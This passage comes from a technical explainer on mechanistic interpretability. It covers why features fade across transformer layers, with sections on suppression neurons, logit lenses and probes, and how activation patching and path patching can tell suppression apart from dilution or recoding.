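Single neurons can also lower the logits of particular tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output weights by the output matrix to see which logits the neuron would raise or lower. The neurons that interested them barely affected most tokens but strongly affected a small group of related ones. A prediction neuron raises the group's logits (for example, those of years between 1700 and 2050), and a suppression neuron lowers them (for example, those of tokens that contain an opening bracket).

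In five GPT2-medium models trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

A neuron that lowers certain logits is suppressing a feature only if it responds to that feature. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons were much more active when the next token belonged to the group whose logits they lower. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years was more active just before a year. They think these neurons activate when a token from the group is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate. This evidence is correlational, so what activates these neurons is less certain than what activates L10H7. Their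 effect on the output is easier to establish, at least in the last layer, because no later layer can compensate for what a neuron writes there.

Lad and colleagues propose a final stage, "residual sharpening", in which the network suppresses irrelevant features, and suppression neurons are part of their evidence for it. They counted these neurons in several model families and found that the number rose sharply near the end of each network. In the best-performing Phi models, suppression neurons made up nearly 25 per cent of a layer. The activity of single suppression neurons could also predict whether the next token ended in "-ing" about as well as the model itself, which supports the idea that these neurons respond to what the model is about to predict.

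Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers from the second half of a model concentrated its predictions on fewer tokens, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth improved benchmark scores. These results fit a sharpening stage but don't show that suppression neurons cause the sharpening, because the repeated layers also contain prediction neurons and attention heads.

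Suppression can sharpen or flatten a prediction. Suppose the leading token has a logit of 3 and the only other candidate has a logit of 1, which gives the leading token 88 per cent of the probability. Lowering the other candidate's logit by 1 raises that share to 95 per cent, while lowering the leading token's logit by 1 reduces it to 73 per cent. L10H7 mostly lowers the leading token, which spreads probability out. A suppression neuron can have either effect, depending on which tokens it lowers in a given context.

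The evidence for residual sharpening also concerns tokens more than features. Counting the neurons that lower particular logits doesn't show that any of them removed, say, a word's meaning from the residual stream, so the late decline in Lad and colleagues' word-meaning probes could have a different cause. Their description doesn't establish whether the removed features would have changed the prediction, so this could be either suppression or erasure after use.

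More recently, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) looked for removal in the weights of 12 newer models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, they compared the directions that neurons detect with the directions they write, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In every model, the median similarity was positive in the early layers and negative at the end, so early neurons tend to strengthen what they detect and late ones tend to weaken it. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons that clearly weaken what they detect "depletion neurons" and suggest that they carry out residual sharpening.

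Removal by writing the negative would produce this pattern, which extends well beyond GPT-2. But the weights show only what a neuron can do. Each neuron in these models has a gate, a second set of input weights that controls its activity. A slightly negative gate value reverses the sign of the neuron's output, so a depletion neuron can strengthen the direction it usually weakens. The analysis also doesn't test whether the model's output depends on the depletion, so it can't distinguish suppression from erasure after use.

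*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons that become active on the same inputs in separately trained models. In layers 10 and 11, more than 90 per cent of these neurons stayed that way between checkpoints at least 100,000 training steps apart. Gurnee and colleagues had found that nearly all such neurons in late layers raise or lower the probability of particular groups of tokens, so these roles seem to be a stable product of training. The 2025 result covers both kinds of neuron, so it doesn't isolate suppression.

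Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron whose effect could count as both dilution and suppression. In the last layer of GPT2-medium, it writes a large vector that barely affects any logit directly but makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation scales everything else down. When the researchers fixed the neuron at higher values, the probabilities became more even, while the ranking of the right token hardly changed. The neuron therefore produces dilution, and if it does so in response to an overconfident prediction, it is also suppressing that prediction. The experiment can't show what normally triggers the neuron, because the researchers set its activity by hand.

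### Forbidden answers in Llama-2

In the cases so far, the model had learned to produce the opposition on ordinary text. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) created it with an instruction instead. They told Llama-2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word without using a forbidden word, then asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. The forbidden word was either the right answer, "California", or, as a control, an irrelevant word such as "Florida". Across their dataset, forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000.

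The 7-billion-parameter model has 1,057 components that write to the last position: the initial token vector, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. Wang and colleagues took one component's output from the run in which the right answer was forbidden and put it in place of the same component's output in the control run. They kept all the other outputs fixed, so later components could not react to the change. The importance of component i is then

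L(S − rᵢ + rᵢ′) − L(S)

where S is the final residual stream in the control run, rᵢ is the component's output in that run, and rᵢ′ is its output when the right answer is forbidden. L gives the log-odds of the right answer, log(p / (1 − p)). The more negative the result, the more the component contributes to holding back the answer.

The researchers ranked the components by importance, then replaced them together, starting with the most important. Replacing the first 35 (28 heads and 7 MLPs) made the right answer less likely by as much as replacing all 1,057. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models needed 36 and 34, although they have more components. The other components may still be active, since some heads push towards the forbidden answer and may offset others that push against it.

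The 35 components did not share one simple mechanism. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word, on average, about 20 per cent of their attention, compared with under 1 per cent for the remaining heads, and they tended to lower whichever token they attended to. But one of the ten gave the forbidden word only 0.04 per cent of its attention, while a head outside the ten attended to the word more and had a stronger tendency to lower it. Wang and colleagues could not fully work out how even one of the suppressive heads directs its attention, and described the components as a whole as closer to "messy heuristics" than to a simple algorithm.

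The suppressive heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer, so they seem to respond to what the model is about to answer as well as to the instruction. They can also suppress a right answer that isn't forbidden. With "floor" as the forbidden word, the model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3 per cent. When the researchers described the assistant as being "from California", this fell to 17.7 per cent and "San Francisco" became the top answer. They then replaced the output of just the most important suppressive head with its output from a normal run, and "California" returned to first place with 37.3 per cent.

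The case for suppression is weaker for some of the other 35 components, because the importance score compares two runs. Suppose an MLP adds 2 to the logit of "California" in the control run and nothing when "California" is forbidden. Patching its output from the forbidden run into the control run lowers that logit, so the MLP scores as important even though it only stopped raising the logit and never lowered it. To identify suppression, a researcher has to check whether the component's own output lowers the answer's logit, as Wang and colleagues did for the attention heads but not for the seven MLPs.

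## Why can probes and the logit lens not decide between the explanations?

The evidence for copy suppression in GPT-2 Small came from a head's weights and from ablation. Many claims about fading are based on much less evidence, often only a curve showing a probe's accuracy or a logit-lens probability falling from layer to layer.

Researchers can produce a probe curve in two ways. They can train a new probe at every layer, which we call a refitted probe, or train one probe at an early layer and apply it unchanged to later layers, which we call a transferred probe.

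Suppose layer 5 stores a feature f, which is either 1 or −1, as the pair (f, 0). A probe trained there predicts f from the sign of the first number. If a later layer stores the feature as (0, f), the transferred probe reads only a zero and does no better than chance. If the later layer stores it as (−f, 0), the transferred probe is always wrong. A probe refitted to the later layer is always right in both cases, because the feature is still fully present.

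To change (f, 0) into (−f, 0) in a residual stream, a component must write (−2f, 0). A component that suppressed the feature and overshot would write the same thing. Whether the change is recoding or suppression depends on what later layers do with the reversed signal, which neither kind of probe measures.

A fall in a refitted probe's accuracy is better evidence that information was lost, but the information may remain in a form that this kind of probe can't detect. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so it can't reliably tell whether two random bits differ, even when the layer holds both. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, can learn to get every case right.

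A powerful enough probe can compute a feature that the network never computed. Given the digits of a multiplication problem, it could learn to multiply and would then find the "answer" in the first layer. Its success on new data therefore shows that the information is there, but not that the network computed the feature. A flexible probe's failure doesn't show that the information is gone, because the probe may have too few training examples, the feature may be in a still more complicated form, or the information may be at another token position.

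### A probe that is wrong most of the time

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that could confirm valid inferences but not spot contradictions. Given the premise that Alice is married to Bob, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct accepted the conclusion that Alice is married to Alice. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in a set of 16,384 items. The study was mainly about steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector seemed to repair the fault, but it actually pushed the model towards answering "contradiction" whatever the question.

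To locate the fault, Yuan and Vlachos trained linear probes on activations from the first 20 per cent of the layers to predict whether the model's answer was right, then applied them to the last 40 per cent. The probes' error rate rose from 0.75 per cent in the early layers to 86.1 per cent in the late ones for the Llama model, and from 3.2 to 86.3 per cent for a Gemma model. With two possible answers, random guessing gives an error rate of 50 per cent, so the late errors were systematic. Yuan and Vlachos concluded that the late activations had become misaligned with the form the probes had learned.

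If the probe's answers really were reversed, the information had survived, because flipping each answer would give 86.1 per cent accuracy. The result would then be evidence that the feature was recoded or that a component overshot, not that the feature disappeared.

The error rate could also arise because the probe gives the same answer for every late activation, in which case we could learn nothing from it about what the late layers contain. Such a probe is wrong whenever the other answer is correct, so its error exceeds 50 per cent if the other answer is more common. The study's steering results suggest that this may have happened. Llama's accuracy before steering was 15.03 per cent on about 146,000 cases, which matches the size of the probe's data. If these are the same cases, a probe that always answered "right" would have an error of about 85 per cent, close to the reported 86.1. For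 a Qwen model, the same calculation gives 58.9 per cent, and the reported late error is 58.5.

The results from a DeepSeek model are even harder to explain by shifting representations. Its probe had an error of 97.3 per cent in the early layers, before the representations had shifted. The stuck-probe calculation gives an error of 96.5 per cent.

Yuan and Vlachos also tried a nonlinear probe, a small network with 128 hidden units. Its late-layer error of 83.4 per cent doesn't rule out that the information was there in nonlinear form, though they took it to. The main text presents this probe alongside the transferred ones, and if it was also transferred, its failure shows only that the information is no longer in its early form. The appendix says it was trained on late-layer activations. In that case the error is hard to explain, since a probe with two options can keep its error at or below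 50 per cent by always choosing the more common one.

The two authors are more cautious about the cause than about the information. They concede that a probe could fail because of compression in the late layers, a general shift in the activations, unrelated activity that drowns out the feature, or the feature being spread over many directions. They also point out that nearly all of the model's correct answers were "entailment" (a valid inference), so the probe may have detected which answer the model was going to give. None of this evidence identifies a component that acted against the feature.

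### How much of the signal comes from the prompt?

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 mildly awkward requests, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases. Jalal-Kamali trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask one.

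With 8,192 activations and 100 examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored the probe only on examples it had not been trained on, and repeated the procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, which is 0.5 for a probe that always gives the same answer. The probe's score rose from 0.63 at the first layer to a peak of 0.87, and from layer 16 on it exceeded the score from every shuffled run.

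The control used Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. A probe on its activations still reached 0.72. Jalal-Kamali argues that the requests that led to a clarifying question were more ambiguous, and that any competent model represents ambiguity. The probe scored 0.22 above chance on the small model and about 0.37 above chance on the large one, so more than half of the apparent signal was available from the prompt alone. Some of the rest may also come from the prompt, because the larger model may represent it in more detail.

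A probe can combine several signals, so a drop in its score doesn't show which signal faded. If the score for the large model had dropped from 0.87 to 0.72 near the output, the model might have lost its leaning towards asking a question, or it might have kept that leaning but stopped representing how ambiguous the prompt was. Shuffling the labels can't distinguish these cases, because it breaks their link to the prompt as well as their link to the behaviour.

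A stable probe score can be misleading too. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked three models questions such as what month comes two months after March. Changing the activations at the starting month shifted the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, changes at the final token had the largest effect. A probe at the starting month might still identify the month in those last layers, even though the feature it detects would by then have little effect on the answer.

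### A falling probability with nothing acting on it

The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the wrong thing. But it reports probabilities, which competition can lower without changing the token's own logit. If only two tokens are in contention, with logits a for the right one and b for its rival, the right token's probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Only the difference a − b matters. Starting from logits of 3 and 1 at layer 20, the right token's probability could fall by layer 30 in at least three ways. In the first, nothing acts on the right token at all:

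| What the later layers did | Right token's logit | Rival's logit | Right token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the rival | 3 → 3 | 1 → 5 | 0.88 → 0.12 |
| Wrote against the right token | 3 → −1 | 1 → 1 | 0.88 → 0.12 |
| Doubled the stream's length without favouring either token | 3 → 1.5 | 1 → 0.5 | 0.88 → 0.73 |

Plotting logits instead of probabilities helps only partly. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's output unchanged, so a logit has no natural zero point. Adding 4 to both final logits in the second row gives those in the first. A researcher can compare the right token's logit with a reference, such as the average logit of the whole vocabulary. But in the last row, it might fall relative to that reference even though no component has opposed the token, because the final normalisation shrinks the logits when the stream grows. A flat logit doesn't rule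 out suppression either, because a component may be raising the rival in response to the right answer.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

These examples assume that the lens gives the correct logits at layer 20, although it leaves out everything that later layers add. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that using the lens means assuming that a middle layer already stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. But only the last layers have to use directions that suit the output matrix.

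*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* compares each token's average probability under the logit lens with its average probability in the model's real output, over many positions in ordinary text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the real outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits. The lens therefore gives some tokens too much probability in the middle layers on all kinds of text, and those tokens will seem to fade later even when they are unrelated to the input. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the current input token. To guard against this bias, a researcher can compare a token's curve with its average curve on unrelated text.

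The tuned lens is a partial remedy. It passes the state h from layer ℓ through a learned matrix A and adds a learned vector b before applying the logit lens:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The matrix can undo a rotation, and the vector approximates what later layers add on average. The researchers trained one pair, called a translator, for each layer so that the result matched the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

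Like transferred probes, the tuned lens's translators also show how far representations drift. In Pythia 12B, a translator trained for one layer usually worked almost as well at neighbouring layers. Its errors grew when the covariances of the two layers' activations (how the activations vary together) were less alike. Another test supports the idea that the tuned lens uses real features of the model. When the researchers ablated directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, those with more influence on the lens's output also tended to have more influence on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

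However, the tuned lens can hide suppression, because its translators are trained to match the model's final output. If a late head regularly lowers the logits of repeated words, the translator for an earlier layer may learn to lower them too. The curve would then show little or no drop at the head's layer.

Petrowitsch and colleagues summarise a related criticism from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer when a model works through an intermediate step that it doesn't write down. That paper instead proposes a Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the final state, averages this over 1,000 varied prompts, and uses the resulting matrix in place of the remaining layers.

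The J-lens can find concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it also doesn't show why they fade. The paper describes a prompt that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the J-lens until the last few layers, where the next number in the count replaced them. The model might have suppressed these words, dropped them because they were no longer needed, or strengthened the next number until it outranked them.

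### The same method on different models

A lens that works on one model may not work on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa, which builds on the logit lens. DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the final one. It assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually, so a late rise should point to the correct answer.

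Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using questions that tempt people into false answers. DoLa raised one score, the share of probability given to correct answers, from 0.41 to 0.52 in Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Pythia 6.9B. The score changed by at most 0.01 in six other models and fell from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. The logit-lens curves suggest one possible reason why DoLa often didn't help. In several models, correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until they rose sharply at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers does little to separate them.

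Different lenses can also disagree about the same layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, the tuned lens's top predictions are mostly very common tokens, while most of the logit lens's top predictions are outside the 1,000 most common. But the choice of lens doesn't always matter. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made no significant difference, though this was an exploratory check with a single training run. The newer J-lens isn't reliably better than the logit lens. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that it scored worse at all 11 layers compared.

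The logit lens can also miss a feature that affects a model's behavior. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studies models trained to have known quirks. In nearly every case, the lens found no signal above the noise at layer 7, the middle layer, but it did much better at layers 14 and 15. For the models with a quirk about Italian food, however, steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at the later ones, so a researcher who relied on the lens would have wrongly dismissed the middle layer.

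### Identical curves from different networks

Better probes and lenses still couldn't identify why a feature fades, because different mechanisms can produce identical curves. Suppose that in two networks a feature has strength x at layer 20 and strength 0 at layer 21, because a head writes −x along the feature's direction. The head in network A reads x, while the head in network B reads another feature, y, which happens to equal x in every text the researcher has collected. If the networks are otherwise the same, all their activations on those texts match, so every probe and lens result will match too, even though only network A's head is responding to the feature.

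The second question, whether the output would have differed if the feature had remained, has the same problem. In networks C and D, the head reads x and removes it. This is suppression in C, because its later layers would have used the feature, but only clearing away in D, where they would have ignored it. Since the feature is gone by layer 21 in both networks, their activations and outputs can be identical on every text.

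To tell A from B, a researcher has to change x while keeping y the same and see whether the head's output changes. To tell C from D, the researcher has to restore x at layer 21 and see whether the model's answer changes.

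## How does activation patching test for suppression?

Activation patching overwrites one activation inside a running network, and the rest of the network then computes from the new value. A researcher can use it to restore a faded feature, or to hide the feature from one component while every other component still receives it.

### Two runs and a replacement

The method starts from two inputs that are as alike as possible except for the property under study. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They call the first input clean and the second corrupted, although there is nothing wrong with the second sentence. The procedure has five steps:

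1. Run the model on the clean input and save its activations, which researchers call caching.
2. Run the model on the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted input again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved one. A site can be the residual stream at one layer and token position, or the output of one head or MLP.
4. Let the later layers compute from the altered state as usual, and measure the output.
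5. Repeat for every other site of interest.

If the model now answers "Paris" to a sentence about the Colosseum, the patched site carried information about which landmark the sentence named.

To measure the output, researchers often use the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The recovery score then gives the share of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores:

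recovery score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is (2 + 3) / (4 + 3), or about 0.71. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that scores outside this range are valid, since a patch can overshoot the clean output or move the model further from it. The score means little if the clean and corrupted outputs are nearly the same, because the denominator is close to zero.

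The choice of metric matters especially for suppression. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 Small on sentences about John and Mary, where two heads lower the logit of the right name: L10H7, the copy-suppression head, and L11H10. The right name's probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted runs, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. L11H10's effect of −0.022 therefore didn't stand out from the ordinary variation among heads. With the logit difference, which has no lower limit, they detected both heads.

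The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Zhang and Nanda trace it to Judea Pearl's 2001 work and to Vig and colleagues, who applied it to language models in 2020. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to look for where GPT models store facts. They made the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in matched words instead, because noise can put a model into states that ordinary text never produces.

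### Patching in both directions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the patch matters. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether it is enough to restore the clean behaviour. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for that behaviour.

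The two directions of patching can give different results for the same component. Suppose component C responds only if A and B are both active. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B still has its corrupted value, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring either A or B is enough, and corrupting just one has no effect.

A component that suppresses a feature does so when the feature is present, so noising is the natural way to test for suppression. The researcher runs the model on the input with the feature and replaces the component's output with its output from the run without the feature. Noising most components that matter to a task makes the answer worse, but noising one that works against the answer makes it better. If two components can each suppress the feature alone, replacing only one may change nothing, so the researcher should also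 replace suspected components together.

Patching in the other direction is harder to interpret. If a component writes −3 units in response to a feature, copying its output into a run without the feature leaves that run with −3 units of the feature, a state that may never occur otherwise. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of forbidden answers. The model represented the answer "California" in both of their runs, and only the instruction differed, so the copied output subtracted from a signal that was already there.

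### How patching differs from ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats patching and ablation as two forms of the same causal test. But the two test different things.

An activation carries many pieces of information at once. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", an activation may indicate that the text is in English, that the subject is a landmark, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating it could damage the answer by removing any of these. Patching in an activation from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of sentence the same.

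A test for suppression needs this narrower kind of change because suppression is a component's response to a feature. The test should compare the component's output when the feature is present with its output when the feature is absent. Ablation instead replaces the output with zero or its average, which also removes whatever the component would have written without the feature.

Ablation can also produce unrealistic states. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes a model too far from the activations it could have. Patching instead uses an activation the model produces on another input, although combining it with the rest of a different run may still create an unusual state.

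Controls can make an ablation more informative. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that fills in sudoku-style grids. Some of its attention heads lower the logit of a digit that already appears in the same column, row or box. One of these heads handles columns 4 to 6, and the researchers replaced its output with its average output. The measured suppression effect was 1.43 logits for the target cells and −0.17 for control cells, so the head acts selectively.

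Even so, this is not clear evidence of suppression as defined here. The head responds to a digit already elsewhere in the grid, and it may lower that digit's logit in a cell whether or not the model was already likely to write it there. If so, the head is applying a rule of the puzzle. To show that it responds to how likely the model was to write the digit, the researchers would have to change that likelihood while keeping the digits in the grid the same.

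### Following a single path

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the patched activation. Path patching sends the change to only one chosen component, or only to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that an ordinary patch can't distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and either adds to its effect or cancels part of it. Suppression is the second arrangement when B cancels part of A's effect.

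*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of the John-and-Mary task, introduced path patching. To test the path from a sending head to a receiving component, the researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced the sender's output with its output from a different sentence. They froze all other heads at their original values so the change couldn't travel through them, and recorded what the receiver computed. They then ran the original sentence again, replaced only the receiver's output with the recorded one, and measured the logit difference.

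Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their smallest example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, which add their outputs to the stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own copy:

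output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ writes a feature and f₁ seems to remove it. The researcher uses an input without the feature for x₃ and the original input for the other three copies. Layer f₁ then computes as if f₀ had not written the feature, but f₀(x₁) still adds the feature to the stream. If the feature now survives, f₁ was removing it in response to what f₀ wrote.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* used this kind of path test on GELU-4L, blocking L0H2's output from reaching the six erasing heads but no other components.

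The same technique can isolate a component's direct effect on the output. McDougall and colleagues used it to separate L10H7's direct effect on the logits from its effects through later components. Most of the head's effect on the loss was direct, which justified their focus on how its output lowers the predicted word's logit.

### Four tests for a feature that fades

To study fading with activation patching, a researcher needs a matched pair of inputs, one with the feature and one without. For the feature "hostile review", the pair could be "The waiter was rude" and "The waiter was tall". The researcher also needs to measure both the feature's strength after the suspected component has acted and the model's final output, because either can recover without the other.

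**Restoration.** Put the feature back after it has faded and see whether the output changes. If v is the feature's direction, h the later state and s the earlier strength, the restored state is

h′ = h + (s − v · h)v

The patch sets the activation's projection along the feature's direction v to s and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. If the feature's share has fallen but its raw projection hasn't, restoring the share means raising the projection above its earlier value. This test shows whether the output depends on the loss, but not what caused the loss.

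In a **replacement** test, researchers run the model on the input with the feature, but replace the suspected component's output with its output from the run without the feature. This removes any response the component had to the feature. If that response was suppressing the feature, the feature should regain strength, or its effect on the logits should return. This test is more useful than restoration when a component, such as L10H7, leaves the feature in the stream and lowers only the logits the feature raises, because the stream then has nothing to restore.

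In the **path test**, the researcher hides the feature from the suspected component alone and lets the component recompute its output. This shows whether the component reads the feature directly. In the replacement test, by contrast, the component's output may differ between the runs because an earlier component read the feature and passed on a signal. If replacement has an effect but the path test doesn't, the researcher should look for an intermediate component.

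**Controls.** Repeat the tests with changes that should make no difference:

- For restoration, insert a vector from an unrelated text, or add a vector of the same length in a random direction.
- For replacement, take the component's output from a different text that still contains the feature at the same strength. A text without the feature would not be a proper control here, because it would also remove the response.
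- Check what the component writes on a range of inputs that lack the feature.

If the controls change the output as much as the real tests do, the results say little about the feature. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

| Explanation | Restoration | Replacement | Path | Inputs without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Output changes only if later layers needed the earlier share | Share stays low | Share stays low | Stream grows just as much |
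| Discarding | Output changes only if the answer depended on the lost difference | Feature stays lost | Feature stays lost | No component opposes the feature's direction |
| Recoding | No change, as later layers use the new form | Old form may return, but the new form is missing and the output may get worse | Same as replacement, if the component reads the old form directly | Neither form appears |
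| Erasure after use | No change | Feature returns, output stays the same | Same as replacement, if the component reads the feature directly | The component doesn't write the negative |
| Suppression | Output changes | Feature or its effect returns, and the output changes | Same as replacement, if the component reads the feature directly | The opposition is absent |
| Competition | Nothing to restore | Rival stays high | Rival stays high | Rival rises just as much |
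| Unread feature | No change | No change | No change | No component opposes the feature's direction |

A researcher who measures only a feature's old form could easily mistake recoding for erasure or suppression. To move the feature from the old form to a new one, turning (f, 0) into (0, f), a component has to write (−f, f). If the researcher replaces that output with the component's output from a run without the feature, the old form reappears, just as it would if the component had been suppressing the feature. But the new form is now missing, so later layers that depend on it lose the information.

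The table's description of dilution applies when the stream grows regardless of the feature. If a component instead enlarges the stream in response to the feature, as the last-layer neuron in GPT2-medium may do, replacement restores the feature's share.

To tell competition from suppression, the researcher has to look at the right answer's logit and the rival's logit separately, as well as the difference between them. If a component was raising the rival's logit in response to the feature, that logit falls in the replacement test.

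### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the first is the feature's strength. Just before some block, the state is (4, 3). Its length is 5, so the feature's share is 4/5, or 0.80. On a matched input without the feature, the state is (0, 3).

In case A, the block adds (0, 9) whether or not the feature is present. The state becomes (4, 12), with a length of about 12.65, and the feature's share falls to 0.32. In case B, the block adds (−3, 0), but only when the feature is present. The state becomes (1, 3), with a length of about 3.16, and the share again falls to 0.32.

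In case A the feature is diluted, and in case B a component opposes it. After normalisation to length 1, both states are (0.32, 0.95), so no probe, lens or other reading of the normalised state can distinguish the two cases.

The feature's raw projection is still 4 in case A but has dropped to 1 in case B, so a researcher who checks it can rule out pure dilution in case B. But the drop doesn't show that the block responds to the feature. In a third case, C, the block adds (−3, 0) on every input, so on inputs with the feature, cases B and C have identical states even before normalisation.

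The replacement test separates case B from the other two. On the input without the feature, the block adds (0, 9) in case A, nothing in case B and (−3, 0) in case C. The researcher inserts that output into the run with the feature, where the state before the block is still (4, 3):

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block adds, feature present | (0, 9) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| Block adds, feature absent | (0, 9) | (0, 0) | (−3, 0) |
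| State after the block | (4, 12) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Feature's share | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Share with the block set to zero | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share with the block's output from the feature-absent run | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Setting the block to zero brings the share back to 0.80 in every case. A researcher who relied on zero ablation would conclude that the block in case A suppresses the feature, although it writes the same thing when the feature is absent. Zero ablation can't distinguish dilution from suppression here because it removes everything the block does, including the growth unrelated to the feature.

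Mean ablation does better in this example, but it restores only part of what the block removed in case B. If half of all inputs contain the feature, the block's average output in that case is (−1.5, 0). Inserting this average gives the state (2.5, 3), where the feature's share is 0.64. In cases A and C the block's output never varies, so replacing it with its average changes nothing.

Replacing the block's output in case B showed that the block responds to the feature by opposing it, but not whether this affects the final output. Suppose the final output is the feature's share multiplied by a weight of 10. In case B, it is 3.2 when the block works normally and 8 when the block's output is replaced with its output from the feature-absent run. The block's response lowers the final output, so this is suppression. If the weight is 0, the final output doesn't depend on the feature at this point,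 so it stays at 0 whether or not the block removes the feature, as in erasure after use.

Because this example uses noising, a recovery score of 1 means that the patch had no effect, a score below 1 means that the component was supporting the output, and a score above 1 means that it was working against it. With a weight of 10, the clean output (feature present) is 3.2 and the corrupted output (feature absent) is 0. In case A, the output stays at 3.2, so the score is 1. In case B, the patched output is 8, so the score is 8/3.2 = 2.5. With a weight of 0, the clean and corrupted outputs are equal, so the score is undefined and the researcher has to report the change in the output itself.

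Restoring the share doesn't distinguish case A from case B. To bring the share back to 0.80, the researcher sets the first number to 16 in case A, which gives (16, 12), and to 4 in case B, which gives (4, 3). With a weight of 10, the output rises to 8 in both cases. The output depended on the lost share in both, but only case B had a component that responded to the feature by opposing it.

The path test gives the same result as replacement because the state is the block's only input. If the block in case B receives (0, 3) while the stream keeps (4, 3), the block adds nothing and the share stays at 0.80. In case A, the block still adds (0, 9).

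Two controls also give the expected results. The first uses another text that contains the feature at the same strength but differs in other ways, so that its state is (4, 5). In case B, the block still adds (−3, 0) on that text, so inserting this output into the original run changes nothing. The second control adds 3 units in the wrong direction after the block. This changes the state to (1, 6) and lowers the feature's share further, to 0.16.

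### A rhyme that a model stores but may not use

Ma and Rui (2026) combined several of these tests in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of rhyming couplets. They gave models a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest models showed clear evidence that the line break carried special information about the rhyme.

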